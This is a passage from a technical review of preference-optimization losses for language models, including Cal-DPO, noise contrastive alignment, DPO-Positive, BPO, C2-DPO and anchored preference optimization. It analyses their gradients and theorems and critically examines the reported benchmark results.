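In the bottom row, Cal-DPO pushes the chosen response up with a strength of 28. It also pushes the rejected response up, with a strength of 12, because its reward of −11 is below the target of −5. DPO never pushes the rejected response up. The top row has the same loss as the bottom one, but there the squared terms push the chosen response down. Cal-DPO therefore penalizes drift in either direction, even when it makes the chosen response more likely.

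The squared terms don't prevent likelihood displacement at the first step. They initially push equally hard on both responses, as DPO does, so overlapping gradients can still lower the probability of the chosen one. In the earlier numerical example, both responses lose probability at first, but the rejected one falls faster. The push on the rejected response weakens as it approaches its target, while the push on the chosen one grows. If the gradients stay the same, the chosen response begins to recover after losing only about 0.03 nats, when the rejected response has lost about 0.8.

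### Targets out of reach

This quick recovery depends on β. Xiao and colleagues searched five values between 0.001 and 0.1 and found that small ones typically worked better. When β was too large, the policy stayed close to the reference model and performed poorly. According to their appendix, the experiments used β = 0.001, which puts the targets at +500 and −500 nats.

Most responses can't reach +500. A probability can't exceed 1, so a response with a log-probability of −210 under the reference model, typical of a 300-token answer, can gain at most 210 nats. To see what the loss does when the targets are this remote, expand the squares:

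$$a^2 + b^2 - \frac{a-b}{\beta} + \frac{1}{2\beta^2}.$$

The last term is a constant. The term with $a-b$ rewards a wider margin at a fixed rate, however wide the margin already is, and $a^2+b^2$ penalizes movement away from the reference model. Multiplying everything by β shows that β sets the price of that movement, which explains why a large β holds the policy in place. At β = 0.001 the price is so low that the margin term dominates until the log-ratios reach hundreds of nats. (The factor of 1,000 in front of it doesn't make the training steps huge, since the RMSprop optimizer divides each update by the recent size of the gradients.)

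At β = 0.001, the correction for displacement is much weaker. In the example with overlapping gradients, the chosen response would lose about 3 nats and the rejected one about 80 before the recovery began, both a hundred times more than at β = 0.1. For a policy with log-ratios of +10 and −60, the squares would pull the rejected response back up with a strength of 110 at β = 0.1. At β = 0.001, they push the chosen response up with a strength of 980 and the rejected one down with 880. These pushes are nearly equal, as in DPO, but they lack the gradient weight that helps keep DPO's text from degenerating.

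The training curves nonetheless show the intended effect. On UltraFeedback and a set of Reddit summaries, the log-ratio of chosen responses fell below zero under DPO but rose and stayed positive under Cal-DPO. Rejected responses lost probability under both. If those runs did use β = 0.001, targets of ±500 explain little of the difference, which may come from something else about the training.

### What the labels assume

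Rewards of 1/2 and −1/2 differ by 1, which under the Bradley-Terry model means that the chosen response would win 73% of comparisons. Cal-DPO therefore assumes a 73% win rate for every pair in the dataset. This is more cautious than DPO, whose loss keeps falling as the predicted win rate approaches 100%, but neither method accounts for how much better the chosen response is. If a response wins one comparison and loses another, the sum of its two squared terms is smallest when its log-ratio is 0.

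The two parts of the loss also imply different win probabilities for the same log-ratio margin. The logistic term omits β, so it converts a margin of 10 into a win probability of 99.995%, while the squared terms set 10 as the target for a pair with a 73% win rate. This inconsistency hardly matters in practice because the logistic term has so little influence.

The missing normalizer is a more serious problem. In the derivation of DPO, the optimal policy's log-ratio is $r(x,y)/\beta - \log Z(x)$, and the definition of calibration leaves out $\log Z(x)$. The term cancels in DPO's margin, but not when each response has its own target. (Noise contrastive alignment, which the next section covers, has a loss whose optimum includes the term.)

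Suppose, for example, that the reference model splits its probability for a prompt equally between good responses with a reward of 1/2 and bad ones with a reward of −1/2. With β = 0.1, the optimal policy moves almost all the probability to the good responses. This only doubles their probability, so their log-ratio is +0.7, while that of the bad responses is −9.3. Cal-DPO's targets of +5 and −5 have the correct gap of 10 nats, but both are 4.3 nats too high. To meet the target for every good response, the policy would need a total probability of 74, when the maximum is 1.

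The same conflict arises whenever the training responses come from the reference model. On average, their log-ratios fall below zero as soon as the policy changes, yet the part with $a+b$ pulls them toward zero while the part with $a-b$ pushes the policy to change. A policy can still satisfy both on a finite dataset, because a long response is so improbable that making it 148 times more likely barely lowers the probability of other responses. But the policy can't do this for all the equally good responses missing from the dataset, so hitting the targets means favoring the wording of the training examples to some extent. An NLL term has the same weakness.

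### The two theorems

Xiao and colleagues support the loss with two theorems about an idealized version of it, which averages over all responses the reference model could write and uses their true rewards.

The first theorem is about the contrastive term. In the idealized version, minimizing this term also minimizes the forward KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*\|\pi_\theta)$ from the optimal policy to the trained one. Maximum-likelihood training does the same if each response counts in proportion to $e^{r/\beta}$. The theorem gives the direction of the update as

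$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[(w-\hat w)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big], \qquad w=\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}, \quad \hat w=\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

Training raises the probability of responses that the policy makes too unlikely and lowers the probability of those it makes too likely. In the idealized setting, this is no different from maximum likelihood. Xiao and colleagues prove that the two losses differ only by a constant, so the part with $\hat w$ averages to exactly zero. They present the downward push as an advantage over maximum likelihood, which only pushes responses up, but it appears only when two sampled responses replace the full average, and DPO already has the same push.

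According to the second theorem, the idealized loss is an upper bound on the reverse KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\|\pi^*)$, which RLHF minimizes. Minimizing reverse KL tends to concentrate a model on some of the high-reward responses, while minimizing forward KL tends to spread it over all of them. Xiao and colleagues conclude that Cal-DPO tends to concentrate the model as RLHF does, and that DPO, RLHF and Cal-DPO reach the same optimal policy given enough data and a large enough model.

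The bound doesn't hold as stated. The proof arrives at a sum of squared errors over all responses, then replaces it with an average weighted by the reference model's probabilities, which is smaller. Suppose a prompt has two equally good responses, and the reference model gives one of them a probability of one in a million. Because the rewards are equal, the optimal policy is the reference model. A policy that splits its probability evenly has a reverse divergence of about 6.2 nats, but its idealized Cal-DPO loss is only about 1.2. The large error on the rare response adds little to the weighted average because its weight is only one in a million. Xiao and colleagues designed the method to prevent this kind of shift toward text outside the data.

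The claim of a shared optimum holds only if $\log Z(x)$ is zero, which isn't true in general. The practical effect may be small. In the example with good and bad halves, the RLHF optimum leaves about 0.005% of the probability on bad responses, and the idealized Cal-DPO loss leaves about 0.3%. But the actual training runs also replace the true rewards with ±1/2, so even a correct proof would only guarantee the best policy for those substitute rewards, and the case for Cal-DPO has to rest on its experiments.

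### Calibrated rewards and calibrated confidence

Reward calibration doesn't make a model's confidence reliable. Confidence is calibrated when, for example, 70% of the answers that a model gives with 70% probability are correct. Reward calibration compares a response's probability with the reference model's, without considering whether the response is correct. Suppose the reference model gives the right one-word answer 60% probability on a set of questions and gets 60% of them right. Its confidence is well calibrated, but a target of +5 nats would push the answer's probability toward 100%. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, argue that DPO causes overconfidence because it fits the probability that a response is preferred, rather than the probability that the model should give the response. They trained Qwen3-4B on the same seven tasks with supervised fine-tuning and with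 DPO. The average gap between confidence and accuracy shrank from 0.163 to 0.034 with supervised fine-tuning but only to 0.117 with DPO, and they attribute DPO's improvement to higher accuracy. DPO also made confidence slightly worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. They didn't test Cal-DPO, but its targets come from the same preference labels, so there is no reason to expect it to do better.

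### Reasoning and mathematics

The main experiment started from the supervised version of Zephyr, with 7 billion parameters, and trained it on the binarized UltraFeedback pairs. Besides DPO and IPO, the baselines were f-DPO, which replaces the KL divergence with other measures of distance; SLiC, whose hinge loss stops pushing once the margin reaches 1; and CPO, which drops the reference model and adds an NLL term. IFEval tests whether a model follows checkable instructions, such as a required format, and MATH consists of competition problems. The scores are percentages:

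| Model | IFEval | GSM8K | MATH | ARC | BBH | MMLU-Pro | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 3.21 | 28.13 | 2.04 | 58.28 | 41.09 | 27.64 | 29.36 |
| DPO | 10.49 | 21.76 | 1.36 | 61.26 | 43.27 | 26.73 | 28.44 |
| f-DPO | 11.05 | 23.18 | 1.27 | 62.01 | 42.39 | 25.96 | 28.05 |
| SLiC | 12.45 | 33.74 | 1.38 | 55.38 | 42.33 | 26.52 | 27.93 |
| IPO | 11.52 | 27.14 | 1.25 | 60.84 | 40.59 | 25.87 | 28.15 |
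| CPO | 13.32 | 33.06 | 2.15 | 57.00 | 42.05 | 27.04 | 28.45 |
| Cal-DPO | 21.72 | 34.87 | 2.42 | 63.23 | 43.55 | 28.38 | 29.78 |

Cal-DPO has the highest score in every column. Xiao and colleagues emphasize relative gains of 63.1% on IFEval and 12.5% on MATH over the best baseline. The IFEval gain is also large in absolute terms, at 8.4 points, but the MATH gain is only 0.27 points, from 2.15% to 2.42% of problems solved. On BBH, MMLU-Pro and GPQA, Cal-DPO leads the next-best model by less than 0.8 points. The tables contain no error bars.

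GSM8K is the more useful test of mathematics here. DPO lowered the score by 6.4 points and Cal-DPO raised it by 6.7, and chance in the choice of questions can't explain the 13.1-point difference. This fits the idea that keeping the chosen response's reward from falling preserves arithmetic ability. But SLiC, which sets no target for that reward, scored within 1.1 points of Cal-DPO on GSM8K, though it did much worse on ARC.

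### Where the baselines came from

Xiao and colleagues write that they tuned each baseline thoroughly, following the procedure in *SimPO* (2024), which introduced the reference-free relative of DPO mentioned earlier. On GSM8K and ARC, the only two of these benchmarks that both papers report, the scores for the starting model, DPO, IPO, SLiC and CPO agree to two decimals. Separate training runs would be very unlikely to produce ten matching scores, so these baselines are almost certainly the models trained for *SimPO*.

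This means the baselines were tuned. For DPO, the search covered three values of β and four learning rates from 3 × 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶, with the Adam optimizer. Cal-DPO used RMSprop with a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, at least five times that of any of these baselines. The comparison on UltraFeedback therefore changes the optimizer and learning rate as well as the loss, and part of the gain may come from the first two.

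*SimPO* also lists results from the same setting for two methods that Xiao and colleagues left out of their baselines. KTO, which treats each response as a separate good or bad example, scored 38.51 on GSM8K, and ORPO, which combines ordinary fine-tuning with a comparison of odds, scored 42.15. Both are well above Cal-DPO's 34.87. Neither method uses squared reward targets, so good arithmetic after preference training doesn't require them.

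A single starting model also says little about how a loss will rank elsewhere. The other settings in the same paper show how unstable GSM8K scores are:

| Starting model | Before preference training | DPO | IPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, supervised on chat data | 28.13 | 21.76 | 27.14 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 40.49 | 40.33 | 39.42 |
| Llama-3-8B, supervised on chat data | 46.32 | 38.67 | 22.67 |
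| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 68.69 | 49.81 | 58.23 |

The top row shows the setting in which Xiao and colleagues tested Cal-DPO. In the second row, DPO did almost no damage, so a better loss had little to repair. IPO was 5 points ahead of DPO in the top row but 16 points behind it in the third.

### Summaries, dialogue and film reviews

Xiao and colleagues also trained Pythia, a model with 2.8 billion parameters, on two sets of human preferences. One contains summaries of Reddit posts (TL;DR) and the other contains dialogues rated for helpfulness and harmlessness (Anthropic-HH). GPT-4 compared each model's output with that of the supervised model and with the chosen response in the dataset. The table gives win rates in percent:

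| Method | TL;DR, against supervised model | TL;DR, against chosen response | HH, against supervised model | HH, against chosen response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 71.22 | 57.58 | 69.32 | 59.35 |
| DPO with NLL term | 69.37 | 55.26 | 65.34 | 55.28 |
| DPO-Positive | 72.95 | 58.82 | 68.77 | 57.91 |
| CPO | 73.13 | 58.89 | 72.30 | 63.39 |
| Cal-DPO | 75.61 | 59.37 | 73.52 | 64.61 |

Cal-DPO beats DPO by 1.8 to 5.3 points and CPO by 0.5 to 2.5. With 1,000 comparisons, a win rate near 60% would have a standard error of about 1.5 points, so Cal-DPO's lead over CPO in win rate against the chosen summaries could easily be noise. Adding an NLL term made DPO worse in all four columns, and DPO-Positive helped with summaries but not with dialogue, so keeping the chosen response probable is evidently not enough to improve quality. Xiao and colleagues attribute Cal-DPO's advantage to its targets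 for both responses, though CPO, which has no target for the rejected response, did nearly as well.

The printed examples give reason to doubt the DPO baseline. One of its summaries degenerates into repeating the word "cough", and several of its dialogue answers ramble until they are cut off. Cal-DPO's versions are coherent and often shorter, so a judge's preference for longer text probably doesn't explain its wins. But if the DPO model often produced broken text, part of Cal-DPO's margin may reflect only a more stable run. On AlpacaEval 2, Xiao and colleagues compared Cal-DPO only with DPO and the supervised model, and it had the highest raw and length-controlled win rates.

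A last experiment used film reviews from IMDb. The task was for GPT-2 Large to continue the opening of a review in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier provided the reward, so the true reward was known, unlike in the earlier experiments. The average reward was 0.539 before preference training, 0.617 with DPO, 0.626 with PPO, 0.632 with DPO-Positive and 0.645 with Cal-DPO. Cal-DPO's text was also the most predictable to a GPT-2 model (a perplexity of 32.3, compared with 34.2 for DPO), which usually indicates fluency, although repetitive text also scores well. The results table doesn't show how far each policy moved from the reference model, and a policy can often gain reward just by moving further. It also doesn't compare the trained log-ratios with the classifier's rewards, which would have been the most direct test of whether Cal-DPO calibrates rewards.

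### Adding the squares to other losses

The squared terms don't depend on the logistic term, so Xiao and colleagues also added them to IPO and SLiC. On Anthropic-HH, each calibrated version beat the original.

The algebra suggests a simpler reason for the improvement in IPO: some of it may come from a wider log-ratio margin. At β = 0.1, IPO alone targets a margin of 5 nats, and the squared calibration terms target 10. The combined loss is lowest at about 6.7, with log-ratios of ±3.3, so Cal-IPO misses its calibration targets. Calibration fits SLiC better because SLiC's hinge loss reaches zero at a margin of $1/\beta$, which also minimizes the calibration terms.

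### A later use in antibody design

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied Cal-DPO beyond chat models in *Antigen-specific Antibody Multi-modal Foundation Model for Functional Antibody Design*. Their protein model has 1.4 billion parameters and designs the parts of an antibody that bind to a target. They generated 13,000 candidates and scored them with a reproduction of AlphaFold 3, which predicts how proteins fit together, and with a model of how natural each sequence looks. A candidate was preferred over another only if it was clearly better on both scores, which yielded about 30,000 pairs. Their loss keeps β in the logistic term and averages log-probabilities over the length of the designed regions, so its targets apply per token.

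DPO lowered the probability of both the preferred and rejected sequences, while Cal-DPO kept the preferred ones roughly level and lowered the rejected ones. The trained model's average AlphaFold score rose from 0.870 to 0.892, but the same score was also used to select the training pairs, and the antibodies have not yet been fully tested in the laboratory. The comparison with DPO covers only the training curves. It confirms that Cal-DPO's squared terms can hold the preferred response's probability steady in a very different kind of model, but it doesn't show that the resulting designs are better than DPO's would have been.

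## Other ways to keep the preferred response probable

Cal-DPO sets a target reward for each of the chosen and rejected responses. Most other remedies control less, and one deliberately lowers the chosen response's probability when the training data are weak. DPO pushes the chosen response up exactly as hard as it pushes the rejected one down. Nearly all the other remedies change this balance, so it is a useful basis for comparing them.

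### How hard to push each response

Let $d_w$ be the strength of the upward push on the chosen response and $d_l$ the strength of the downward push on the rejected one. With $s_w$ and $s_l$ again standing for the gradients of the two log-probabilities, a small training step gives

$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) \propto d_w\|s_w\|^2 - d_l\langle s_w, s_l\rangle, \qquad \Delta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x) \propto d_w\langle s_w, s_l\rangle - d_l\|s_l\|^2.$$

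Chen, Wu and colleagues solve these for the outcome most people want, in which the rejected response doesn't rise and the chosen one doesn't fall. If the cosine ρ of the angle between the gradients is positive, this requires

$$\rho\,\frac{\|s_l\|}{\|s_w\|} \;\le\; \frac{d_w}{d_l} \;\le\; \frac{1}{\rho}\,\frac{\|s_l\|}{\|s_w\|}.$$

This range is called the disentanglement band. In the earlier example, the chosen gradient has length 1, the rejected gradient has length 2 and the cosine is 0.6, so the band runs from 1.2 to 3.3. Below the band, as with DPO's ratio of 1, both responses lose probability, and above it both gain. The band narrows as the two gradients become more alike, as happens when two solutions differ in a single digit. With a cosine of 0.95, it would run only from 1.9 to 2.1, leaving little room for error.

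Their remedy keeps the original loss and rescales its gradients so that the ratio stays near $\|s_l\|/\|s_w\|$, the middle of the band on a logarithmic scale. (They call the method reward calibration, but it sets no target for any reward.) If the current ratio is $r$ and the desired one is $r^*$, the method multiplies the chosen response's gradient by $\sqrt{r^*/r}$ and divides the rejected response's gradient by the same number. In the example, this raises DPO's ratio from 1 to 2. The chosen response then gains about 0.57 nats instead of losing 0.2, and the rejected one loses 1.13 instead of 2.8, so the margin grows by 1.7 instead of 2.6.

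Measuring full gradients for every pair would take a lot of computation, so Chen, Wu and colleagues use only the gradients of the output layer, or of the last adapter layers when they train a small set of added weights. They smooth the estimates with a running average. With this method, training Mistral-7B took 11.4 hours instead of 11, and full training of the much smaller Pythia-410M took 59 minutes instead of 50.

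On Mistral-7B, the method's large gains for DPO and for another loss, DDRO, are hard to trust. Without rescaling, both runs had failed with identical scores of 11.66 on MMLU-Pro, 29.12 on BBH and 22.70 on ARC. This match is easier to explain if both models always picked the same option than if they were damaged in different ways, so it looks like a breakdown in the runs or their evaluation rather than likelihood displacement. The results for Pythia-2.8B are more believable. Rescaling raised DPO's average over four benchmarks from 26.9 to between 28.4 and 29.0, depending on the smoothing, and the rescaled model's answers to the AlpacaEval 2 prompts won 70.6% of comparisons, as judged by DeepSeek V3.2.

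The band describes one small step on one pair, so updates on other pairs can still move the chosen response.

### Noise contrastive alignment

Noise contrastive alignment (NCA), which Chen, He and colleagues introduced in 2024, judges each response by itself. The idea comes from a guessing game. Someone draws a response either from the ideal policy $\pi^*$ or from the reference model, with equal chances, and a classifier has to guess the source. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the response came from the ideal policy is

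$$\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi^*(y\mid x)+\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} = \sigma\!\left(\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right).$$

If the trainable policy replaces $\pi^*$, the classifier is just the sigmoid of a log-ratio, and training the classifier trains the policy.

Nobody can sample from the ideal policy, but one can take samples from the reference model and give each a weight of $w = e^{r(x,y)/\alpha}/Z(x)$. Here α is the strength of the KL penalty, which NCA keeps separate from the β in the implicit reward. Each response then counts $w$ times as a sample from the ideal policy and once as a sample from the reference model, so its loss is $-w\log\sigma(\hat r)-\log\sigma(-\hat r)$. Setting the derivative to zero gives $e^{\hat r}=w$, or

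$$\hat r(x,y) = \frac{r(x,y)}{\alpha} - \log Z(x).$$

With β = 1, this equals the log-ratio of the optimal policy, including the normalizer that Cal-DPO leaves out. In the earlier example of a prompt with half good and half bad responses, NCA's optimum is therefore +0.7 and −9.3, which a policy can reach, rather than +5 and −5.

Preference pairs come without numerical rewards. Chen, He and colleagues handle them by letting α shrink to zero, which puts all the weight on the chosen response:

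$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NCA}} = -\log\sigma(\hat r_w) - \tfrac12\log\sigma(-\hat r_w) - \tfrac12\log\sigma(-\hat r_l).$$

The chosen response appears twice in the loss, first as a sample from the ideal policy and then, alongside the rejected response, as a sample from the reference model. The first term raises its implicit reward and the second lowers it. They balance when $1-\sigma(\hat r_w) = \tfrac12\sigma(\hat r_w)$, which gives $\sigma(\hat r_w) = 2/3$ and an implicit reward of ln 2, about 0.69. The rejected response appears only in the last term, which keeps shrinking as that response's reward falls. The loss therefore sets no lower limit on this reward, although the gradient lowering it fades.

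When β is 1, an implicit reward of ln 2 means that the policy makes a response twice as probable as the reference model does. If a prompt had only two possible responses and the reference model gave each 50%, the ideal policy would reach this value by giving the better one 100%. At β = 0.1, however, an implicit reward of ln 2 requires a log-ratio of 6.9 nats, which makes the chosen response 1,024 times as probable as under the reference model. So pairwise NCA can also set a target that a policy could not reach for every good response.

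The table applies NCA, with β = 0.1, to the three cases that DPO treats identically. It omits the common factor β from the pushes, and a minus sign means a downward push. DPO's pushes are +0.45 and −0.45 in every row.

| Log-ratio of chosen response | Log-ratio of rejected response | DPO loss | NCA loss | NCA push on chosen | NCA push on rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +11 | +9 | 0.598 | 1.602 | −0.13 | −0.36 |
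| +1 | −1 | 0.598 | 1.339 | +0.21 | −0.24 |
| −9 | −11 | 0.598 | 1.555 | +0.57 | −0.12 |

At the start, both rewards are zero and NCA pushes equally hard on the two responses (0.25 each), so the chosen one can still lose probability. The push on the chosen response then becomes relatively stronger. With the overlapping gradients from the example, the chosen response would start to recover after losing about 0.1 nats, when the rejected one had lost about 3. In the bottom row of the table, the push on the chosen response is more than four times as strong as that on the rejected one.

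### NCA on reasoning and chat

Chen, He and colleagues compared NCA with DPO on UltraInteract, a set of preference pairs for mathematics, coding and logic problems. They mixed it with pairs from UltraFeedback and trained Mistral-7B and the larger Mixtral 8×7B for one pass over the data at β = 0.1. The table shows percentage scores on six of their eight tests and the average over all eight.

| Test | 7B before | 7B, DPO | 7B, NCA | 8×7B before | 8×7B, DPO | 8×7B, NCA |
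|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBH (mixed reasoning) | 60.9 | 61.7 | 60.8 | 75.6 | 74.9 | 75.6 |
| HumanEval (coding) | 28.1 | 31.7 | 26.8 | 61.0 | 47.6 | 62.8 |
| MATH | 5.8 | 6.4 | 11.7 | 40.1 | 35.3 | 41.6 |
| GSM-Plus (word problems) | 28.5 | 12.1 | 32.3 | 57.6 | 55.8 | 61.5 |
| SVAMP (word problems) | 26.9 | 34.1 | 65.3 | 85.9 | 67.3 | 86.8 |
| ASDiv (word problems) | 35.8 | 46.1 | 74.3 | 87.5 | 75.7 | 86.9 |
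| Average of eight tests | 24.5 | 25.5 | 35.7 | 56.3 | 50.1 | 57.9 |

NCA beat DPO by 10.2 points on the small model and 7.8 on the large one. On the small model, nearly all of the advantage came from the three sets of simple word problems, and NCA lowered the HumanEval coding score below its starting value. On the large model, NCA raised the starting average by only 1.6 points, so most of its lead came from DPO losing 6.2. In the same experiments, the probability of chosen responses fell under DPO and rose under NCA, which fits the idea that even a small drop in that probability can hurt performance in mathematics. Both methods used the same β, though, and a better setting for DPO might have prevented some of its losses.

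NCA had no such advantage in chat. With two UltraFeedback responses per prompt, it scored 7.32 on MT-Bench and 89.9% on the first version of AlpacaEval, while a loss that is practically the same as DPO scored 7.38 and 90.7%.

When Chen, He and colleagues varied β from 0.0003 to 1 and α from 0.01 to 3.33, DPO sometimes collapsed, especially when the policy moved far from its starting point, but NCA did not. They suggest trying NCA when DPO training is unstable, and recommend it for mathematics and coding, where good answers are rare and staying close to the chosen ones matters. For summaries or role-play, they think DPO may be better, because the chosen response is only the better of two and the model has to generalize beyond it.

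NCA uses the same four log-probabilities as DPO, so it requires no extra computation. Its drawback is that the model follows the wording of the data more closely. Given an UltraFeedback prompt about whether "a busy crosswalk somewhere in Asia" implies that police had blocked the crosswalk, the NCA model reproduced the dataset's chosen answer word for word, including the line "Confidence: 95%".

### Extra weight on the chosen response

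DPO-Positive, the method that Pal and colleagues proposed for near-identical pairs, acts only when the chosen response falls below its starting probability. With $a$ and $b$ for the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected responses, its loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big[a - b - \lambda\max(0,-a)\big]\Big).$$

When $a$ is positive, the penalty is zero and the loss is ordinary DPO. When $a$ is negative, the bracket becomes $(1+\lambda)a - b$, so the chosen response gets $1+\lambda$ times the weight of the rejected one. According to *Understanding the Logic of Direct Preference Alignment through Logic* (2024), Pal and colleagues used λ from 5 to 500.

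Even the smallest of these values gives a ratio of 6, well above the band in the example. A step with that ratio raises the probability of both responses, but the penalty switches off as soon as the chosen response is back at its starting level, and DPO then lowers it again. With λ = 5, about one step in 25 would be a correction. On average the chosen response would stay level while the rejected one lost 2.6 nats per step, almost as much as under DPO. DPO-Positive therefore keeps the chosen response from falling below its starting level but doesn't push it higher. In the mathematics experiment by Sun and colleagues, it averaged 3.9 points more than DPO.

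An NLL term works all the time. It adds $-\lambda\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$ to the loss, sometimes divided by the response's length, and changes the ratio of pushes to

$$\frac{d_w}{d_l} = 1 + \frac{\lambda}{\beta\,\sigma(-m)},$$

where $m$ is the margin. DPO's own push weakens as the margin grows, but the NLL push doesn't, so the ratio keeps rising. With β = 0.1 and λ = 0.05, it is 2 at the start, 5 at a margin of 2 and about 76 at a margin of 5. In the example it would leave the top of the band at a margin of 1.3, after which the rejected response would gain probability too. Chen, Wu and colleagues observed this pattern with CPO, which combines an NLL term with a margin loss. Its ratio often reached or passed the upper edge of the band, and both responses became more probable.

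This may help explain why the NLL term protected refusals but hurt summaries and dialogue in the earlier experiments. Chen, He and colleagues also tried replacing the reference model with an NLL term. NCA scored 7.52 on MT-Bench with a reference model and 5.82 without one, below the untrained model's 6.45. Adding the NLL term to the version without a reference model raised its score to 6.88. Its KL divergence from the starting model was only 0.09, compared with 0.39 for normal NCA, so the term apparently stabilized training by keeping the policy almost unchanged.

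A simpler option is to weaken the push on the rejected response. *DPO-Shift* (2025) multiplies the rejected response's implicit reward by a factor $f$ between 0 and 1 before subtracting it, which fixes the ratio of pushes at $1/f$. In the example, any $f$ from 0.3 to 0.83 would keep the ratio inside the band. But the right value depends on how much the gradients overlap, so a single value can't fit every pair.

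### Tying the two rewards together

Balanced preference optimization (BPO), by Sun and colleagues, replaces DPO's margin with the smaller of two quantities:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BPO}} = \ell\big(\min(\hat r_w,\,-k\,\hat r_l)\big), \qquad 0<k\le 1.$$

The function ℓ can be DPO's logistic loss or another decreasing loss, and $k$ scales the rejected reward relative to the chosen one. Each step acts only on the response with the smaller of the two quantities. If the chosen reward is 0.1, the rejected reward is −1, and $k = 0.3$, the quantities are 0.1 and 0.3, so the step raises the chosen reward. Once the chosen reward passes 0.3, the next step lowers the rejected one.

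Alternating this way balances the pushes suitably without measuring any gradients. Over many small steps, the chosen reward rises by $k$ for every unit that the rejected reward falls. In the example with overlapping gradients, this requires an average ratio of pushes of 1.8 for $k = 0.3$ and 2.4 for $k = 1$, both inside the band. A little algebra shows that the ratio falls inside the band for any pair whose gradients overlap positively but don't point in exactly the same direction. Sun and colleagues prove a weaker statement: if the smaller quantity reaches some value γ, the chosen response is at least $e^{\gamma/\beta}$ times as probable as under the reference model. This follows directly from the definition and doesn't show that training reaches γ.

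Their result of 46.7% with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, against 41.0% for DPO, changes two things at once, because this version of BPO uses a hinge loss. They also tested the balanced margin separately with six losses:

| Loss function | Average accuracy with ordinary margin | With balanced margin |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO) | 41.0% | 44.5% |
| Hinge (SLiC) | 41.7% | 46.7% |
| Squared (IPO) | 43.1% | 43.9% |
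| Exponential | 43.5% | 43.9% |
| Truncated quadratic | 42.4% | 44.3% |
| Savage | 42.7% | 43.7% |

The balanced margin improved results every time, by 0.4 to 5.0 points. BPO also beat DPO on three other models, including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where the average rose from 18.8% to 28.9%.

These averages give tiny tests a lot of influence. Of the 5.7 points between DPO and the best BPO model on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 4.7 come from AIME 2024, where BPO solved seven more problems than DPO. Without AIME, the averages would be 50.8% for BPO and 49.6% for DPO. More than half of the Llama gain comes from AMC 2023, a set of 40 problems. Sun and colleagues give a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, five times the highest rate tried for DPO in *SimPO*, so DPO may have been at a disadvantage if it used the same rate. In their results, a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B with supervised fine-tuning and no preference training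 scored 44.4%, about the same as BPO with the logistic loss.

BPO adds one constant to tune, $k$. The best value was 0.5 for the logistic loss and 0.3 for the hinge loss, so letting the rejected reward move further than the chosen one worked better than strict symmetry. Sun and colleagues say that the method halves computation because each step needs the gradient of only one response. The real saving is smaller, since the model still has to score both responses to determine which gradient to compute.

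C2-DPO also links the two responses, but it limits how much probability the pair can gain or lose together. Asadi, Han and colleagues (2025), in *C-3DPO*, an earlier version of the paper, describe two forms of the limit. The first adds a penalty to the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta(a-b)\big) + \lambda\,(a+b)^2.$$

The penalty is the same $(a+b)^2$ that appears inside Cal-DPO's squared terms, but it sets no target for the margin and has a far smaller weight. Asadi and colleagues use λ = 0.0002, compared with 0.5 in Cal-DPO. When the log-ratios are −9 and −11 and β is 0.1, DPO pushes the two responses apart with a strength of 0.045 each, and the penalty pushes both up with a strength of 0.008. The upward push on the chosen response is then 1.4 times the downward push on the rejected one, which is enough to halt the chosen response's decline in the example. When the log-ratios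 sum to nearly zero, the penalty has almost no effect.

The second form keeps the sum of the two probabilities, rather than the sum of the log-ratios, at its starting value. Suppose the reference model gives the chosen response 2% and the rejected one 1%, and the preference loss is lowest when the chosen response is 20 times as probable as the rejected one. Without a limit, the loss is equally low at 40% and 2% or at 0.4% and 0.02%. With the log-ratio limit, if it holds exactly, the loss is lowest only at 6.3% and 0.3%. With the probability limit, it is lowest only at 2.9% and 0.1%, because the chosen response can gain only what the rejected one loses. This can be very restrictive for long texts. If the rejected response starts 10 nats less probable than the chosen one, the chosen response's probability can rise by at most 0.005% of its starting value.

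The log-ratio form did better in the experiments, though Asadi and colleagues didn't tune λ separately for each form. They trained the supervised version of Zephyr on UltraFeedback and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet compare its answers to 200 prompts with those of a DPO model. They then tested the log-ratio form on MT-Bench, where it outperformed DPO, Cal-DPO and DPO-Positive. This ranking is only weak evidence, because MT-Bench separates similar models poorly and the results are presented as charts without exact figures. The method needs no extra model passes.

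They also found that preventing the chosen response's probability from collapsing was useful, but raising it further did not always give the best model, which counts against the aim of most of these methods. The best results usually came when some responses outside the dataset gained probability.

### When the chosen response should fall

In *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) explain why it can be desirable for the chosen response to become less probable. A preference label means that one answer is better than another, not that it is good. If a model usually writes answers worth 9 out of 10, and a pair contains answers worth 8 and 6, making the 8 more probable could make the model worse. This situation is common, since by their estimate models weaker than Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote about 80% of the chosen responses in UltraFeedback.

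Anchored preference optimization (APO) therefore comes in two versions:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{zero}} = -\sigma(\hat r_w) + \sigma(\hat r_l), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{down}} = \sigma(\hat r_w) - \sigma(\hat r_w - \hat r_l).$$

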